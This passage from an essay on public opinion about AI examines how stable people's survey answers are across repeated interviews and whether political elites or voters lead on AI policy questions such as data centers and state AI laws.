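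Someone who puts the chance of a dangerous world at 50% and hears evidence twice as likely in that world as in a safe one should raise their estimate to 67%. An expert who has already taken that evidence into account should not change theirs. Sensible learning would therefore produce the Harvard pattern, although a careful listener would also allow for the speaker having chosen the evidence.

Newcomers with non-attitudes, meaning no settled opinion, would probably return to their earlier answers within weeks, be swayed just as easily by a skeptic's talk, and change one answer without adjusting related ones. Those who had learned something should mostly keep their new view, respond more to good arguments than to bad ones, and revise related opinions, such as how fast AI should develop. The Harvard survey ended the same evening, so it can't show which of these happened.

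Other experiments give mixed evidence. Jungherr and colleagues ran an experiment that named no party. In it, 38% of people who read about deceptive campaigning with AI wanted to halt powerful AI, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. With about 500 people in each group, the true effect is probably between 3 and 15 percentage points. A short text about campaign tricks raised support for such a drastic measure, which suggests that some of these opinions were not very settled.

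Support for safety testing looks more stable. The University of Maryland gave people a briefing and arguments on both sides, then asked whether AI programs that make decisions should have to pass a government test before use. 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats were in favor. Overall support was 79%, almost the same as the 81% in 2024. Average support can stay the same while many people change sides, so this is only indirect evidence that individual opinions are stable.

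### Asking the same people again

Researchers have to question the same people at least twice to test Converse's prediction that many answers will change between interviews. The best evidence on AI comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. The table shows how closely their answers in the two interviews correlated.

| Question | Correlation between interviews |
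|---|---|
| How often they use AI | .66 |
| AI's expected effect on the country over ten years | .64 |
| How much they have heard about AI | .56 |
| New data centers in their area | .55 |

People don't seem to have been guessing at random. Converse's respondents took the same side twice at a rate equivalent to a correlation of only about .30, if opinion was evenly divided. But his interviews were about two years apart and Annenberg's about four months, so opinions had less time to change between Annenberg's. People's expectations about AI were also nearly as consistent as their reports of how often they used it.

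The .64 correlation probably somewhat overstates how stable people's opinions are. It covers only 1,089 people, most likely because Annenberg left out those who answered "not sure" in either interview. Annenberg published no such correlation for its question on whether government has done too little to regulate AI, so we don't know whether individuals have stable opinions on regulation, even though the overall percentages barely moved.

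Two interviews can't separate real changes of mind from vague questions, but a third would help. If random error is equally large each time, researchers can estimate the reliability of the answers:

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. Suppose r₁₂ and r₂₃ are both .64. If r₁₃ is also .64, reliability is .64 and people's underlying opinions have not changed. If r₁₃ is only .41, reliability is about 1 and the answers changed because people's opinions did. Equal correlations would also fit Converse's mixture of firm believers and guessers. Researchers would then have to check whether the unstable answers came mostly from people who know little about the subject, as Freeder and colleagues did for other issues.

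Few surveys track how individuals' opinions of AI change. Pew's panel interviews many of the same people repeatedly, but *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) compared four of its surveys between 2021 and 2024 and found only two AI topics that appeared in three of them. One was whether people were more excited or concerned, and the average answer was almost identical each time. The survey in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) excludes earlier participants, so it can track the public as a whole but not individuals.

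*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) questioned 114 people three times over more than a year. Their positive and negative attitudes toward AI both declined, but the sample was small, and the study was about dependence on AI rather than its dangers to society.

Evidence on elites is even scarcer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) contacted 352 machine learning researchers who had answered a survey in 2016, and could match 49 of them to new answers in 2019. With so few people, an observed correlation of .5 between the 2016 and 2019 answers would be compatible with a true correlation from about .25 to .69. Researchers therefore can't yet say whether experts' opinions about AI are more stable than the public's.

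### Whether the public leads

Politicians might instead be following voters. Zaller wrote in 1998 that elites influence opinion less than he had claimed, and that even a poorly informed public can focus on what matters to it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center notes that either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach to AI, which gives politicians a reason to follow public opinion closely.

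Among the people Annenberg interviewed twice, the share opposing new data centers in their area rose by 12.5 points in four months, while views of AI's overall effect hardly changed. Opposition grew at least as much among Republicans as among Democrats, and the political scientist Matt Levendusky told WHYY that it was widespread. Republican legislators were much more supportive of data centers than Democratic ones, so if people had followed their party, Republicans should have moved less or in the other direction. National party leaders therefore probably did not lead the change in opinion, though local campaigners and news about electricity bills may have.

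Trump's voters also did not follow him on state AI laws. In late 2025, when he was urging Congress to block such laws, the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* found that 43% of his voters opposed adding such a block to a defense bill and 25% supported it. Many of them may not have known his position, and other Republicans publicly opposed it. The Daily Herald reported that the White House was considering an executive order against state laws even as public opposition grew, and Trump later signed one.

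Timing would help tell the two accounts apart. If elites lead, a party's leaders should take a clear position first, and its most attentive supporters should move toward it soon afterward, with others following later or not at all. If the public leads, opinion should change before politicians' positions do. It should also change most among people whom AI affects directly, such as those living near a planned data center, regardless of how closely they follow politics. Legislators from places where opinion changed early should be the first to change their positions.

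A sudden event, such as a serious accident or a jump in electricity prices, could change the views of politicians and voters at the same time and make it look as if either group had influenced the other. Researchers would therefore need to interview the same voters and track the same legislators several times, starting before the parties settle on their positions. They could test influence in each direction more directly by telling randomly chosen voters where their leaders stand and randomly chosen legislators what their constituents think.
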